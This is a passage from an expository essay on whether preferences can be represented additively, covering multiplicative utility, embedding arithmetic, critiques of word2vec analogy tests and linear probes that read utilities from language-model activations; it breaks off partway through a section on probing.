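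u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x)u₂(y).

The last term is an interaction. If it is zero, we are back at the additive form. Otherwise the formula factors into

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂), where K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂),

provided neither k is zero, and for this reason people call it the multiplicative form. Here is how four pairs of goods might come out for somebody.

| Goods | First alone (k₁) | Second alone (k₂) | Toss for one or the other | Toss for both or neither | Interaction |
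|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A haircut and a mended bicycle | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A left shoe and a right shoe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | +0.90 |
| Two helpings of ice cream | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| An umbrella and a raincoat | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.70 |

The haircut and the bicycle are unrelated, so their utilities add up. The shoes are complements, so the person would much rather gamble on getting both or neither than be sure of getting just one. The umbrella and the raincoat are substitutes, so the person would rather be sure of getting one than take that gamble. Adding the separate utilities would give 0.10 for the shoes and 1.70 for the rainwear, when each pair should have a utility of 1.

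With only two levels of each good, have it or don't, any four utilities fit the formula with the interaction term, so a good fit is not evidence for the formula. It restricts the utilities only when there are more levels or more goods. If there are up to four helpings of ice cream and K stays the same, the first helping is worth 0.70 and the second adds 0.30, so the third must add about 0.13 and the fourth about 0.06, each three sevenths of the one before. The additions shrink but never become negative. If the fourth helping would make the person ill, no multiplicative form fits, because whether they want another helping depends on how many they have had, which violates utility independence.

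In 1960, Gérard Debreu gave conditions for additivity using preferences between sure outcomes rather than lotteries. If at least three attributes matter, and preferences are complete, transitive and continuous in the amounts, the main requirement is that preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. Some sum of separate scores, v₁(x) + v₂(y) + v₃(z), then ranks all the outcomes correctly. Two attributes also require a cancellation condition: if (x₁, y₂) is as good as (x₂, y₁), and (x₂, y₃) is as good as (x₃, y₂), then (x₁, y₃) must be as good as (x₃, y₁).

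Debreu's scores can rank sure outcomes correctly and still rank gambles incorrectly. Suppose the utility of a holiday is xy, its length x times its daily budget y, where each is either 1 or 4. A fair coin toss between (4, 4) and (1, 1) has an expected utility of 8.5, while a toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4) has an expected utility of 4. The logarithm of xy, log x + log y, is additive and ranks all holidays in the same order, but its expected value is the same for both tosses.

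This makes Kirchner's idea a bit less hopeless than it looks. Consistent labels on sure outcomes determine only how those outcomes are ranked, and an additive score may reproduce that ranking even if the utilities that govern gambles aren't additive. But often no additive score can reproduce the ranking. Many people think ketchup improves chips and ruins ice cream. An additive score gives ketchup the same value in both cases, so it must get one of these comparisons wrong, whatever scale it uses.

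### Moving the sum into the embedding

Kirchner accepted that the utility of both ice creams isn't the sum of their separate utilities, but he thought a basis could still work. By u(chocolate) he had meant u(emb(chocolate)), where emb is a text embedding. He suggested that one might design the embedding so that the vector for both flavours is the sum of the vectors for each, and utility could then be "naively linear" in the vectors. He said he was very uncertain about this.

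Kaarel was confused by the reply, with good reason, since it runs together two conditions that can hold or fail separately. One is additive composition:

emb(A and B) = emb(A) + emb(B).

The other is a linear read-out, as in the last layer of a scoring network:

u(X) = w · emb(X) + c.

Now suppose that both hold. Then

u(A and B) = w · emb(A and B) + c
= w · (emb(A) + emb(B)) + c
= (w · emb(A) + c) + (w · emb(B) + c) − c
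= u(A) + u(B) − c.

This is again additive utility, up to a constant. The proof doesn't depend on the embedding's dimension or on what is embedded, whether sentences, programs or anything else. Where utilities aren't additive, at least one of the two conditions must fail.

The constant c can't account for the difference. If "A and nothing" is the same outcome as A, additive composition makes the vector for nothing zero, so c is the utility of getting nothing, which is 0 on the scale in the table of goods. c must also be the same for all goods, but the shoes would need it to be −0.90 and the rainwear would need it to be 0.70.

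Additive composition also depends on what "and" means. In logic, "it rains and it rains" is the same statement as "it rains", so emb(A and A) equals emb(A). Additivity makes it 2 × emb(A) as well, so emb(A) must be zero for every outcome A. The condition only makes sense if "and" puts separate things together, such as two bowls. Kaarel's examples described whole lives, which don't combine like that because a person gets only one.

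### Adding the vectors and bending the utility

One solution is to keep additive composition and give up the linear read-out, as a well-known model from economics does. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people value the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves, and that one good usually has several characteristics. In his basic model, the characteristics of a collection are the sums of those of its parts, but utility can be a nonlinear function of the totals.

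Suppose food has two characteristics, sweetness and savouriness. Vanilla ice cream is (4, 0), chocolate is (5, 0) and risotto is (0, 4). Let a food's utility be the square root of its sweetness plus the square root of its savouriness.

| Food | Vector | Utility | Sum of the separate utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | (4, 0) | 2 | |
| Chocolate | (5, 0) | 2.24 | |
| Risotto | (0, 4) | 2 | |
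| Vanilla and risotto | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Vanilla and chocolate | (9, 0) | 3 | 4.24 |

The vectors add up in every row, but the utilities add up only for the ice cream with the risotto, which have no characteristic in common. A collection of shoes can also be described by a vector, with the number of left shoes first and the number of right shoes second. Suppose its utility is the smaller of the two numbers. A left shoe is (1, 0) and a right shoe is (0, 1), and each has utility 0 alone. Together they are (1, 1), which has utility 1, while two left shoes are (2, 0), which has utility 0.

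The curved function has to take the characteristics as separate inputs. If we added up all the shoes and then applied a curve to the total, two left shoes would get the same score as a pair. With separate inputs, the function can be as complicated as the person's tastes.

This is a problem for the basis proposal. We can compute the vector for vanilla and chocolate together from their separate vectors, but we can't compute the utility of having both from the utility of each. Someone who tires of sweetness after six units could agree with the table about each flavour alone and still assign the combination a utility of 1. To find the curve, we have to ask about combinations. A modest number of questions may be enough if each characteristic has its own curve. But if the characteristics interact in arbitrary ways, we again have to cover a space with many dimensions, which takes far too many labels.

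Lancaster also did not think that characteristics always add up. He allowed that goods in combination may have characteristics that they don't have separately, and gave the example of a dinner party, which can be more than a meal plus a social gathering.

### A vector for every combination

The other solution keeps the linear read-out but drops additive composition. Each combination gets its own vector, which needn't be the sum of its parts' vectors. For the shoes in the table of goods, we could use three coordinates: whether there is a left shoe, whether there is a right shoe, and whether there is a pair.

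- left shoe: (1, 0, 0)
- right shoe: (0, 1, 0)
- both: (1, 1, 1)

Weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 give the correct utilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 1. The first two vectors add up to (1, 1, 0), which isn't the vector for both goods together. The third coordinate is the interaction term of Keeney and Raiffa's formula, treated as a feature with its own weight. Similarly, a coordinate for "umbrella with raincoat" with a weight of −0.70 would account for the interaction in the rainwear example, and a coordinate for "ketchup with ice cream" would account for the one in the ketchup example.

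A linear read-out can represent any utility function on a finite set of combinations if the basis has a coordinate for every interaction, but this can make the basis very large. Twenty things need 20 coordinates if their utilities add up. If any two of them can interact, the 190 pairs bring the total to 210. Interactions between three things add 1,140 more. Allowing every possible interaction brings the total to 1,048,575, one for each combination other than nothing, so the basis is again the full list of outcomes.

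If only pairs interact, we still need only 210 questions instead of a million, and Kirchner could fairly call this a basis. But this assumes that every outcome is a list drawn from twenty known things. An outcome such as "moving to Cardiff after the divorce" has no predefined parts, so someone has to decide what they are before counting the pairs.

A trained network can avoid additive utility in both ways, at different layers. Suppose its input is the number of left shoes and the number of right shoes, a hidden layer computes the smaller of the two, and the last layer multiplies that by a weight. At the input, vectors add and utility is nonlinear, as in Lancaster's theory. At the last hidden layer, utility is linear but vectors don't add, because a left or right shoe alone gives 0 and the pair gives 1. Whether such a network "assumes a linear space" therefore depends on the layer. Its utility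 would have to be additive only if vectors added and utility was linear at the same layer.

### Where the coordinates come from

Both solutions require someone to supply either the curve or the extra coordinates. Kaarel doubted that an embedding made without preference data could supply either. He saw no reason for utility to be linear in existing embeddings of natural language or of a programming language, and no attractive way to build an embedding in which it would be. Preference data might reveal the right embedding, but the embedding was meant to come before the preferences, and the same data would probably give the utilities directly.

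This is a strong objection to an embedding that is both small and accurate. Suppose two vectors represent ice cream with and without ketchup, and a linear read-out with ten coordinates correctly predicts that a certain person will hate the ketchup version. If the same person likes ketchup on chips, a general coordinate for ketchup can't explain both preferences. One of the ten coordinates must separate bad uses of ketchup from good ones, and whoever chose that coordinate had already learned which uses are bad from this person or from people like them.

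This argument is weaker against a large embedding. Anyone can learn from text that shoes come in pairs, or that an umbrella and a raincoat both keep off the rain, without asking people what they prefer. An embedding could contain coordinates for thousands of such facts, and for combinations like ketchup with ice cream. It would then represent the distinctions that preferences depend on, while leaving open whether a given person cares about them.

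But the person's comparisons must then determine all the weights, and fitting thousands of weights takes far more answers than fitting ten. Kirchner wanted an embedding so well matched to human values that a few scores would determine the rest, and people's preferences are the only evidence of which few coordinates matter to them. Kaarel himself suggested, as a compromise, training the embedding on other people's preferences and then fitting only the weights to the person in question. He wasn't sure that this was still Kirchner's proposal.

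## Do word embeddings add up?

Kirchner hoped for a basis because of word arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported this in 2013 for word2vec, a program that represents each word in a large body of text as a vector of a few hundred numbers. Nobody had trained the program to do this arithmetic. If we can add and subtract the meanings of words, perhaps we can do the same with outcomes described in words.

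### How word2vec makes its vectors

Word2vec uses only information about which words appear near each other. It pairs each word in the text with its context, the words a few places to either side. For every real pair, it makes k false pairs by drawing words at random. It then adjusts the vectors so that a simple formula separates the real pairs from the false ones.

Each word gets two vectors, w for its appearances in the middle and c for its appearances as context. The formula for the probability that a pair is real is S(w · c). S is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and w · c is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. As with fitted scores, the best value is the log-odds. Words i and j form a real pair with probability p(i, j), and chance alone would pair them with probability p(i)p(j), so the best vectors satisfy

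wᵢ · cⱼ = log( p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j)) ) − log k.

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg derived this in 2014. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Suppose "king" would appear near "crown" in 5 of every billion pairs by chance, but in the text it does so in 500 of every billion. The PMI is then log 100 = 4.61, and with k = 5 the dot product should be 4.61 − 1.61 = 3.00.

In practice, word vectors only approximate this. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has ten billion such dot products, but with 300 numbers per vector, only 60 million numbers determine them.

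The formula suggests why the arithmetic might work. "Beard" probably appears near "king" more often than near "queen". Suppose the ratio is the same as for "man" and "woman", and that this is true of every context word x:

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman).

Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences between dot products. The vectors king − queen and man − woman then have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, the two differences must be equal, so king − man + woman equals queen and the four words form a parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves that the converse also holds for vectors that fit the formula exactly, so four words form a parallelogram only if the ratios match for every word in the vocabulary.

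### How the test is scored

Mikolov and colleagues turned the example into a test with 19,544 questions, usually called the Google analogy set. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", the program computes king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

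The usual software also excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. This rule can be the only reason the right word comes out, as it is for these five made-up vectors.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with king − man + woman |
|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 10) | 0 |
| king | (2, 10) | 0.20 |
| woman | (10, 0) | 1 |
| queen | (10, 2) | 0.98 |
| bread | (−6, 8) | −0.60 |

The step from "man" to "king" is (2, 0) and the step from "woman" to "queen" is (0, 2). They are at right angles, so this space has no common direction for royalty. The sum king − man + woman is (12, 0), and the nearest word is "woman". The rule excludes "woman", so the answer is the next nearest word, "queen", which counts as correct. Subtracting the step instead of adding it, woman − king + man, gives (8, 0) and the same answer, so the test has detected only that "queen" is close to "woman".

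### The critics

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, looked for this effect in word2vec vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. When he dropped the rule that excludes the question's own words, the nearest word was the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second in another 5%.

He also tried to get the right answers without the analogy. Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word got 70% of the plurals right, because "bananas" is close to "banana". Taking the step in the opposite direction still got 45% of them. Over all 14 categories, the usual method got 60% right and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the arithmetic did help.

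If the vector from one kind of word to another is the same for every pair, it should work equally well in both directions. Linzen found that accuracy fell from 69% to 17% when he reversed the questions about American cities and their states, and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals. A single vector could never have worked exactly for the states, because adding it to "Chicago" and to "Springfield" could give "Illinois" both times only if the two cities had the same vector.

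The Google set was also easy. More than half of its questions about meaning, as opposed to grammar, are about countries and their capitals. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a more balanced set of 99,200 questions on 40 relations. They tested GloVe, a program similar to word2vec, which got 80.4% of the Google questions right but only 28.5% of the new ones. They also tested vectors computed directly from co-occurrence counts, which did well and badly on the same relations as GloVe. The table gives some results for these vectors.

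| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens, Greece | 77% |
| Regular plurals | student, students | 71% |
| Comparatives | strong, stronger | 61% |
| Two-way opposites | up, down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa, couch | 16% |
| Animals and their young | cat, kitten | 2% |
| Animals and their shelters | fox, den | 0% |
| Nouns with "-less" | life, lifeless | 0% |

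The famous example of "king" and "queen" belongs to the category in the fifth row, where three out of four answers were wrong. A typical mistake was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to" with "potatoes".

A low score does not prove that the vectors lack the information. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found that one pair of words gives a poor estimate of the step because individual words have quirks. Averaging over many pairs improved accuracy. Adding a check of how well a candidate fit the right class of words, such as colours, improved it further, by up to 30% for some vectors and relations.

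Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, argued against using these regularities as a model of how words relate, because the method depends on the words in a pair already being close together. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the parallelogram with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. The parallelogram matched those judgements better for some kinds of relation than for others, and the paper gives evidence that the geometry of vector spaces itself limits the match.

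Natalie Schluter raised another problem in 2018. Training on contexts tends to place words of the same class near each other, so countries form one group and capitals another. The vector from any country to any capital then points in roughly the same direction, even if the city is the capital of a different country.

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the exclusion rule also affected "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", which people often cited as proof that word vectors absorb prejudice. The software could not have answered "doctor", because "doctor" was in the question. Without the rule, the answer was "doctor". Removing the rule also lowered accuracy on the Google set from 74% to 21%, and from 75% to 47% for a variant that multiplies and divides cosines instead of adding and subtracting them.

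Nissim and colleagues object to this way of finding human biases in word vectors, though they don't deny that the biases are there. One reason is that researchers can pick a striking word from far down the list of answers. In one case they checked, the reported word was at position 7,172 on average.

### Regularities that survive

These studies show that the test is bad, but its conclusion could still be true. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) set out to separate whether the test is sound from whether its conclusion is true in *Analogies minus analogy test*.

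They first explained why the words in the question win so often. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1, and write s for the cosine between "woman" and "queen". After adding the step from "man" to "king" to "woman", we end up closer to "queen" than to "woman" only if

(king − man) · (queen − woman) > 1 − s.

The squared length of the step from "woman" to "queen" is 2(1 − s). If the other step is equally long, the condition holds only when the cosine between the two steps is greater than ½, which means they point within 60 degrees of each other. In word2vec, the average cosine between steps was about 0.30 for the most regular type of relation and lower for the others. The literal test therefore usually fails, even when the steps have a good deal in common.

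The steps in the made-up vectors above are unrealistically short. Fournier and colleagues found that real steps are about as long as the word vectors themselves, although some critics had implied that short steps were part of the problem. Real steps lead away from the starting word, but in a direction where there are no other words.

The average cosine is not a good measure of regularity either, for the reason Schluter gave. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs, such as France with Paris and China with Beijing, with shuffled ones, such as France with Beijing and China with Paris. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that the steps from one word to the other are more parallel in two true pairs than in two shuffled pairs. Chance gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives their results for word2vec on the 40 relations of Gladkova and colleagues.

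| Type of relation | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Average cosine between steps | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (strong, stronger) | 69% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Word formation (life, lifeless) | 16% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Facts (Athens, Greece) | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Word meanings (sofa, couch) | 6% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Accuracy on factual analogies was no worse without the rule that excludes words in the question as answers, probably because one of those words is sometimes correct. For example, blood is to red as cherry is to red.

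The last column is the best evidence for the regularities. True pairs are clearly more parallel than shuffled ones for inflection, but barely so for facts. Pairs drawn from mismatched categories had a higher average cosine (0.26) than the real facts did. Much of the apparent success with facts seems to come from how words group into classes. Numberbatch, the best of the six sets of vectors in the study, also draws on a database of general knowledge. It scored 0.92 for inflection and 0.67 for facts.

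Word vectors contain consistent directions, but the clearest ones are for grammar, such as the difference between "strong" and "stronger". Kirchner needed directions for what makes one outcome better than another, which is a very different relation.

### Why the parallelogram is only approximate

The condition on ratios is hard to check because it covers every word in the vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived a simpler one. For a pair such as France and Paris, it uses the probability of finding "Paris" near "France" multiplied by the probability of finding "France" near "Paris". Under their assumptions, the distance between the two vectors depends only on this product and shrinks as the product grows. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so an exact analogy requires the product to be the same for every pair in the relation. The other two sides must also have equal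 lengths, and the four word vectors must lie in one plane. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a four-sided figure that crosses itself can also satisfy them.

Real text satisfies these conditions better for some kinds of words than for others. For well-known capitals, one standard deviation in the product corresponds to a factor of about 1.8, and the arithmetic gave the right answer to 95.4% of the questions. For currencies, the factor is about 7.4, and accuracy was 9.2%. Currencies also appear near their countries' names much less often than capitals do, with a median of 19 times in Wikipedia compared with about 3,400, so the vectors fit them less well. Words with several meanings also cause problems. The counts for "open" and "high" combine every use of those words, not just the ones that make "open is to closed as high is to low" sensible to a person.

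Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, instead wrote out the errors. They say "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together if the same words appear around "king" as appear where "man" and "royal" occur together. The vector for "king" is then the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal" plus three errors. The first measures how far the paraphrase is from perfect, the second measures how much more often "man" and "royal" occur together than chance would predict, and the third measures the same thing separately for each context word.

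If two words occur together fifty times as often as chance predicts, the second of these errors is log 50 = 3.9, which is larger than the dot product for "king" and "crown" above. Goods that interact, such as a left shoe and a right shoe, often appear together in text. Adding their word vectors is therefore likely to be inaccurate in the same cases as adding their utilities.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent theory of why the analogies work as well as they do. It treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and assumes that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. Under this assumption, the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance is a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm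 is a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors built from these logarithms consist of a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute, so analogies between attributes hold exactly.

Without the logarithm, the analogies hold only under special conditions. Vectors built from the raw ratios have extra coordinates that encode products of attributes, and these spoil the analogies as the number of dimensions grows. Vectors built from Wikipedia behaved the same way, and their accuracy was higher with the logarithm.

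The theory also explains an earlier finding that gender analogies survive when researchers delete all the places where "king" occurs with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on. Korchinski and colleagues explain that gender affects how often "king" occurs with every other word, so the deleted pairs are a tiny part of the evidence. In another simulation, they kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise to the counts, and the analogies still held well.

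They call the model a great simplification. It does not account for words with several meanings, like "bank", or for attributes arranged in a hierarchy. It also requires attributes to affect the surrounding text independently. Even if they do, they need not affect a person's preferences independently.

### Analogies are not sums

A space of word vectors can pass every analogy test without being additive. Yet Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017) note in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality* that completing analogies had become a common way to demonstrate that word vectors are compositional, which means that the meaning of a whole can be built from its parts.

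Take two attributes, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and put royal first and female second.

| Word | Vector | Vector after adding (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, −1) | (4, 4) |
| woman | (−1, 1) | (4, 6) |
| king | (1, −1) | (6, 4) |
| queen | (1, 1) | (6, 6) |
| king − man + woman | (1, 1) | (6, 6) |
| king + woman | (0, 0) | (10, 10) |

The analogy king − man + woman gives "queen" in both columns. Its coefficients, 1, −1 and 1, add up to 1, so shifting every word vector by the same amount shifts the result by that amount too. The plain sum king + woman shifts by twice that amount, as a sum of utilities did when the zero moved. Success with analogies therefore doesn't show where the zero of the space is, but the sum of two vectors depends on it.

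The errors that Allen and Hospedales derived differ in the same way between analogies and sums. In an analogy, the errors from words occurring together come in matching pairs with opposite signs, so they can cancel. In a plain sum, they have no obvious relation to each other and cancel only by chance, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. Word2vec's − log k term also cancels in an analogy, but a sum of two words contains it twice, while a single word should contain it only once, so with k = 5 every dot product is 1.61 too low.

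Some sums of word vectors do give sensible results. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues found that "Vietnam" plus "capital" is close to "Hanoi". The logarithms explain this too, because adding dot products multiplies the ratios behind them, so the sum is close to words that fit both contexts. Similarly, "vanilla" plus "chocolate" should be close to words that people use near both of them, such as the names of other flavours. That is different from representing the outcome of getting both vanilla and chocolate.

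Rare words also count for more in a sum. Under the assumptions of Ethayarajh and colleagues, rarer words have longer vectors, so the sum of "the" and "apple" is closer to "apple" than to "the". They could not test this result, because the sum of two words isn't a word that occurs in text. They see the extra weight as an advantage, because rare words usually carry more information. It would be a strange way to weight outcomes, since how rarely people write about something is a poor guide to how much they want it.

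There is one kind of analogy that would support a basis. Its four corners are getting neither flavour, getting vanilla, getting chocolate and getting both:

emb(both) = emb(vanilla) + emb(chocolate) − emb(neither).

The coefficients here add up to 1, so the position of the zero doesn't matter. This is the right version of additive composition for outcomes, and with a linear read-out it gives the additive utility formula that passed the same check. The questions about capitals, plurals and actresses don't test it, because the fourth word is never a combination of the second and third.

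### From words to sentences

Outcomes are usually described in whole sentences, and the oldest way to embed a sentence is to add or average its word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues listed indifference to word order as a limitation of word vectors. "Swap the risotto for the shoes" and "swap the shoes for the risotto" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same sum. Every utility function of that sum gives both swaps the same score, even though anyone who wants one will probably dislike the other.

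Negation causes a similar problem. If "not" simply adds a vector n, then

emb(not A) = emb(A) + n,

and with a linear read-out, negating an outcome changes its utility by the same amount for every A. But not stubbing a toe is good news, and not getting the ice cream is bad news. Negating twice should also bring us back to A, which requires 2n = 0, so "not" could have no effect at all. A linear space can handle negation by reflecting vectors through a point instead of adding a word, but then the embedding has to treat "not" as an operation.

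Many systems average word vectors so that long texts don't get long vectors, but this leads to a different mistake. If the vector for getting both flavours is halfway between the vectors for each, a linear read-out puts its utility halfway between their utilities. That is the right utility for a coin toss between the flavours, but not for getting both.

Many sentence embeddings are also scaled to length 1. The sum of two such vectors has length 1 only if they are 120 degrees apart, which is unlikely for two sentences about ice cream. If their cosine is 0.8, the sum has length 1.90. Scaling it back to length 1 multiplies it by about 0.53, so the result is again close to an average.

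Modern sentence embeddings come from transformers, which process words together with their positions rather than adding up fixed word vectors. They can therefore distinguish the two swaps and represent "not" as an operation. How closely they follow the four-cornered formula has to be measured, and a careless measurement would repeat the mistakes of the analogy test. For example, "I get vanilla and chocolate" shares most of its words with "I get vanilla", so the two embeddings will be close regardless of how "and" is represented. A fair test needs shuffled combinations for comparison, like those of Fournier and colleagues, and must allow the sentences in the question as possible answers.

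Even if word embeddings added up perfectly, Kirchner would not get what he wanted, because a linear read-out would then make utilities add up too, which is wrong for shoes and umbrellas.

### Concepts that are not single directions

The arithmetic of "king" and "queen" also suggests that each concept has its own direction, and that a word's position along it reflects how much of the concept the word has. This fits attributes like royal or female, but not every concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and do the same for the months. Changing a model's internal position on the circle affected its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

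Placing the days of the week on a circle takes two coordinates, because the week wraps around, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a linear read-out of both coordinates can favour any part of the week, such as the weekend. But its values rise to one peak and fall away on both sides, so the two best days are always neighbours. If someone's favourite days are Wednesday and Saturday, representing their preferences takes a nonlinear function of the two coordinates, or extra coordinates.

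When an embedding represents some concepts as circles, we can't find a basis by listing the concepts, giving each a direction and asking a person to score the directions one at a time. The day of the week, for example, has no single direction to score. It may still be possible to read utility from the embedding.

### How much of the hope remains

The first step of Kirchner's inference from word vectors to outcomes fails. The success with "queen" depended partly on a rule about which answers were allowed, and even a perfect score on the test would not have shown whether vectors for combinations add up. These experiments fall far short of supporting the claim that meanings in general form a space with addition and subtraction.

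The weaker claim that vectors trained only on text have consistent directions for some attributes has held up, and there is now a reasonable theory of why they do. A linear read-out can use these directions if each combination has its own vector. Kaarel doubted whether utility would be linear in vectors made without any preference data. Word analogies can't settle that, since none of them involves judging which of two things is better.

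## Can utility be read linearly from a language model?

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector. A modern language model computes each token's vector using the text before it, so one vector can represent a whole outcome, including how its parts interact. If a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector gives the outcome's utility, Kaarel was too pessimistic about embeddings made for other purposes.

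Early work on learning utilities from text couldn't settle this question because it trained the whole model. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of tests of moral judgement. For its utilitarianism task, people ranked short scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and the researchers trained text models to score the more pleasant scenario in each pair higher. Training changed the models' features as well as the final-layer weights, so high accuracy on the task doesn't show whether utility could be read linearly from the original features.

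Researchers can test this with a linear probe. They freeze the model, give it a description of an outcome X, and record its activations, the numbers it computes at some layer. Then they fit only the weights and constant of a linear read-out from those numbers.

A probe can also find patterns that aren't there. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, has 5,376 activations per token at each layer. A probe fitted to 4,000 outcomes has more weights than outcomes, so some choice of weights will almost always reproduce the training scores exactly, even if the scores are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on outcomes it wasn't trained on.

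We have a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to find features in a transformer, because some of the parts that pass information along are linear. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any feature these linear parts can decode must lie along the same directions in every context. The theorem doesn't cover features that the model uses only nonlinearly. When they trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic with a nonlinear final layer, that layer got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe got only about 20%. Experiments are needed to find out whether models decode utility linearly.

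### Choices between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function, and whether a probe can read that function from the activations. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and 23 models of very different sizes. They gave each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

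There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. The researchers asked about only some of them, using earlier answers to pick the pairs likely to be most informative. For the same number of questions, this gave more accurate scores than picking pairs at random.

They then fitted a Thurstone model that gives each outcome its own average utility and its own noise level. This is a table of 1,000 free numbers, two per outcome. Because the noise levels are separate, it can represent a language model whose choices are consistent for some outcomes, such as those involving money, but erratic for others, such as those involving parrots.

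A table of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples were circular. A model that answered by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

The researchers used the same comparisons for the probe but computed each outcome's average utility and noise level from the model's activations. In small models, the probe predicted choices less accurately than the table did. The gap was narrower in larger models, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models contain representations of utility.

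The comparison with the table is a less demanding test than it looks. A table can predict choices only between outcomes it has scores for, so a fair comparison uses new pairs of outcomes that were already in the training data. But a large model has thousands of activations, so a linear probe can usually reproduce any set of scores for only 500 outcomes, and it could match the table by memorising it. The reported accuracy is also that of the best layer for each model, which makes the probe look slightly better than it is. Testing the probe on outcomes left out of its training data would give stronger evidence.

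### Lotteries and quantities

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, the property that gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities their meaning. They asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a score to each lottery as if it were one more outcome. This score was closer to the weighted average of the prizes' scores in larger models. The same was true when the prompt gave no probabilities, for example when the outcome was a party winning an election and any of several candidates might win it for the party.

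Kirchner hoped that the spacing of fitted scores would match the lottery scale, and this experiment tests that more directly than his own did. If the spacing were arbitrary, we would not expect a lottery's score to fall at the average of its prizes' scores. The agreement is only approximate, though, and it concerns the choices of models, not people.

Quantities behave differently from probabilities. For outcomes of the form "N units of X", Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

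u(N) = a ln(N) + b,

and report that it often fits very well. Doubling the quantity then gives

u(2N) = a ln(N) + a ln(2) + b = u(N) + 0.69a.

So doubling the quantity adds a fixed amount to the utility. The table shows the curve for a = 1 and b = 1.

| Units | Utility | Added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 0.11 |

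If utility were additive, every unit would add the same amount. Kirchner's conclusion that u(A) = 0.5 × u(2A) therefore doesn't hold for these models, even though the larger ones roughly satisfy the expected utility rule he started from. That rule doesn't require utility to be additive, as the ice cream example showed. A model with these utilities would be indifferent between two units for certain and an even chance of one or four, which averages two and a half units.

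### Tasks the probe had never seen

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested probes on new items. They showed a model two tasks and had it choose one and carry it out, rather than asking it to imagine states of the world. The 6,000 tasks included real requests from chatbot users, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task from the choices, then trained a probe to predict that utility from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose its settings and 1,000 to test it.

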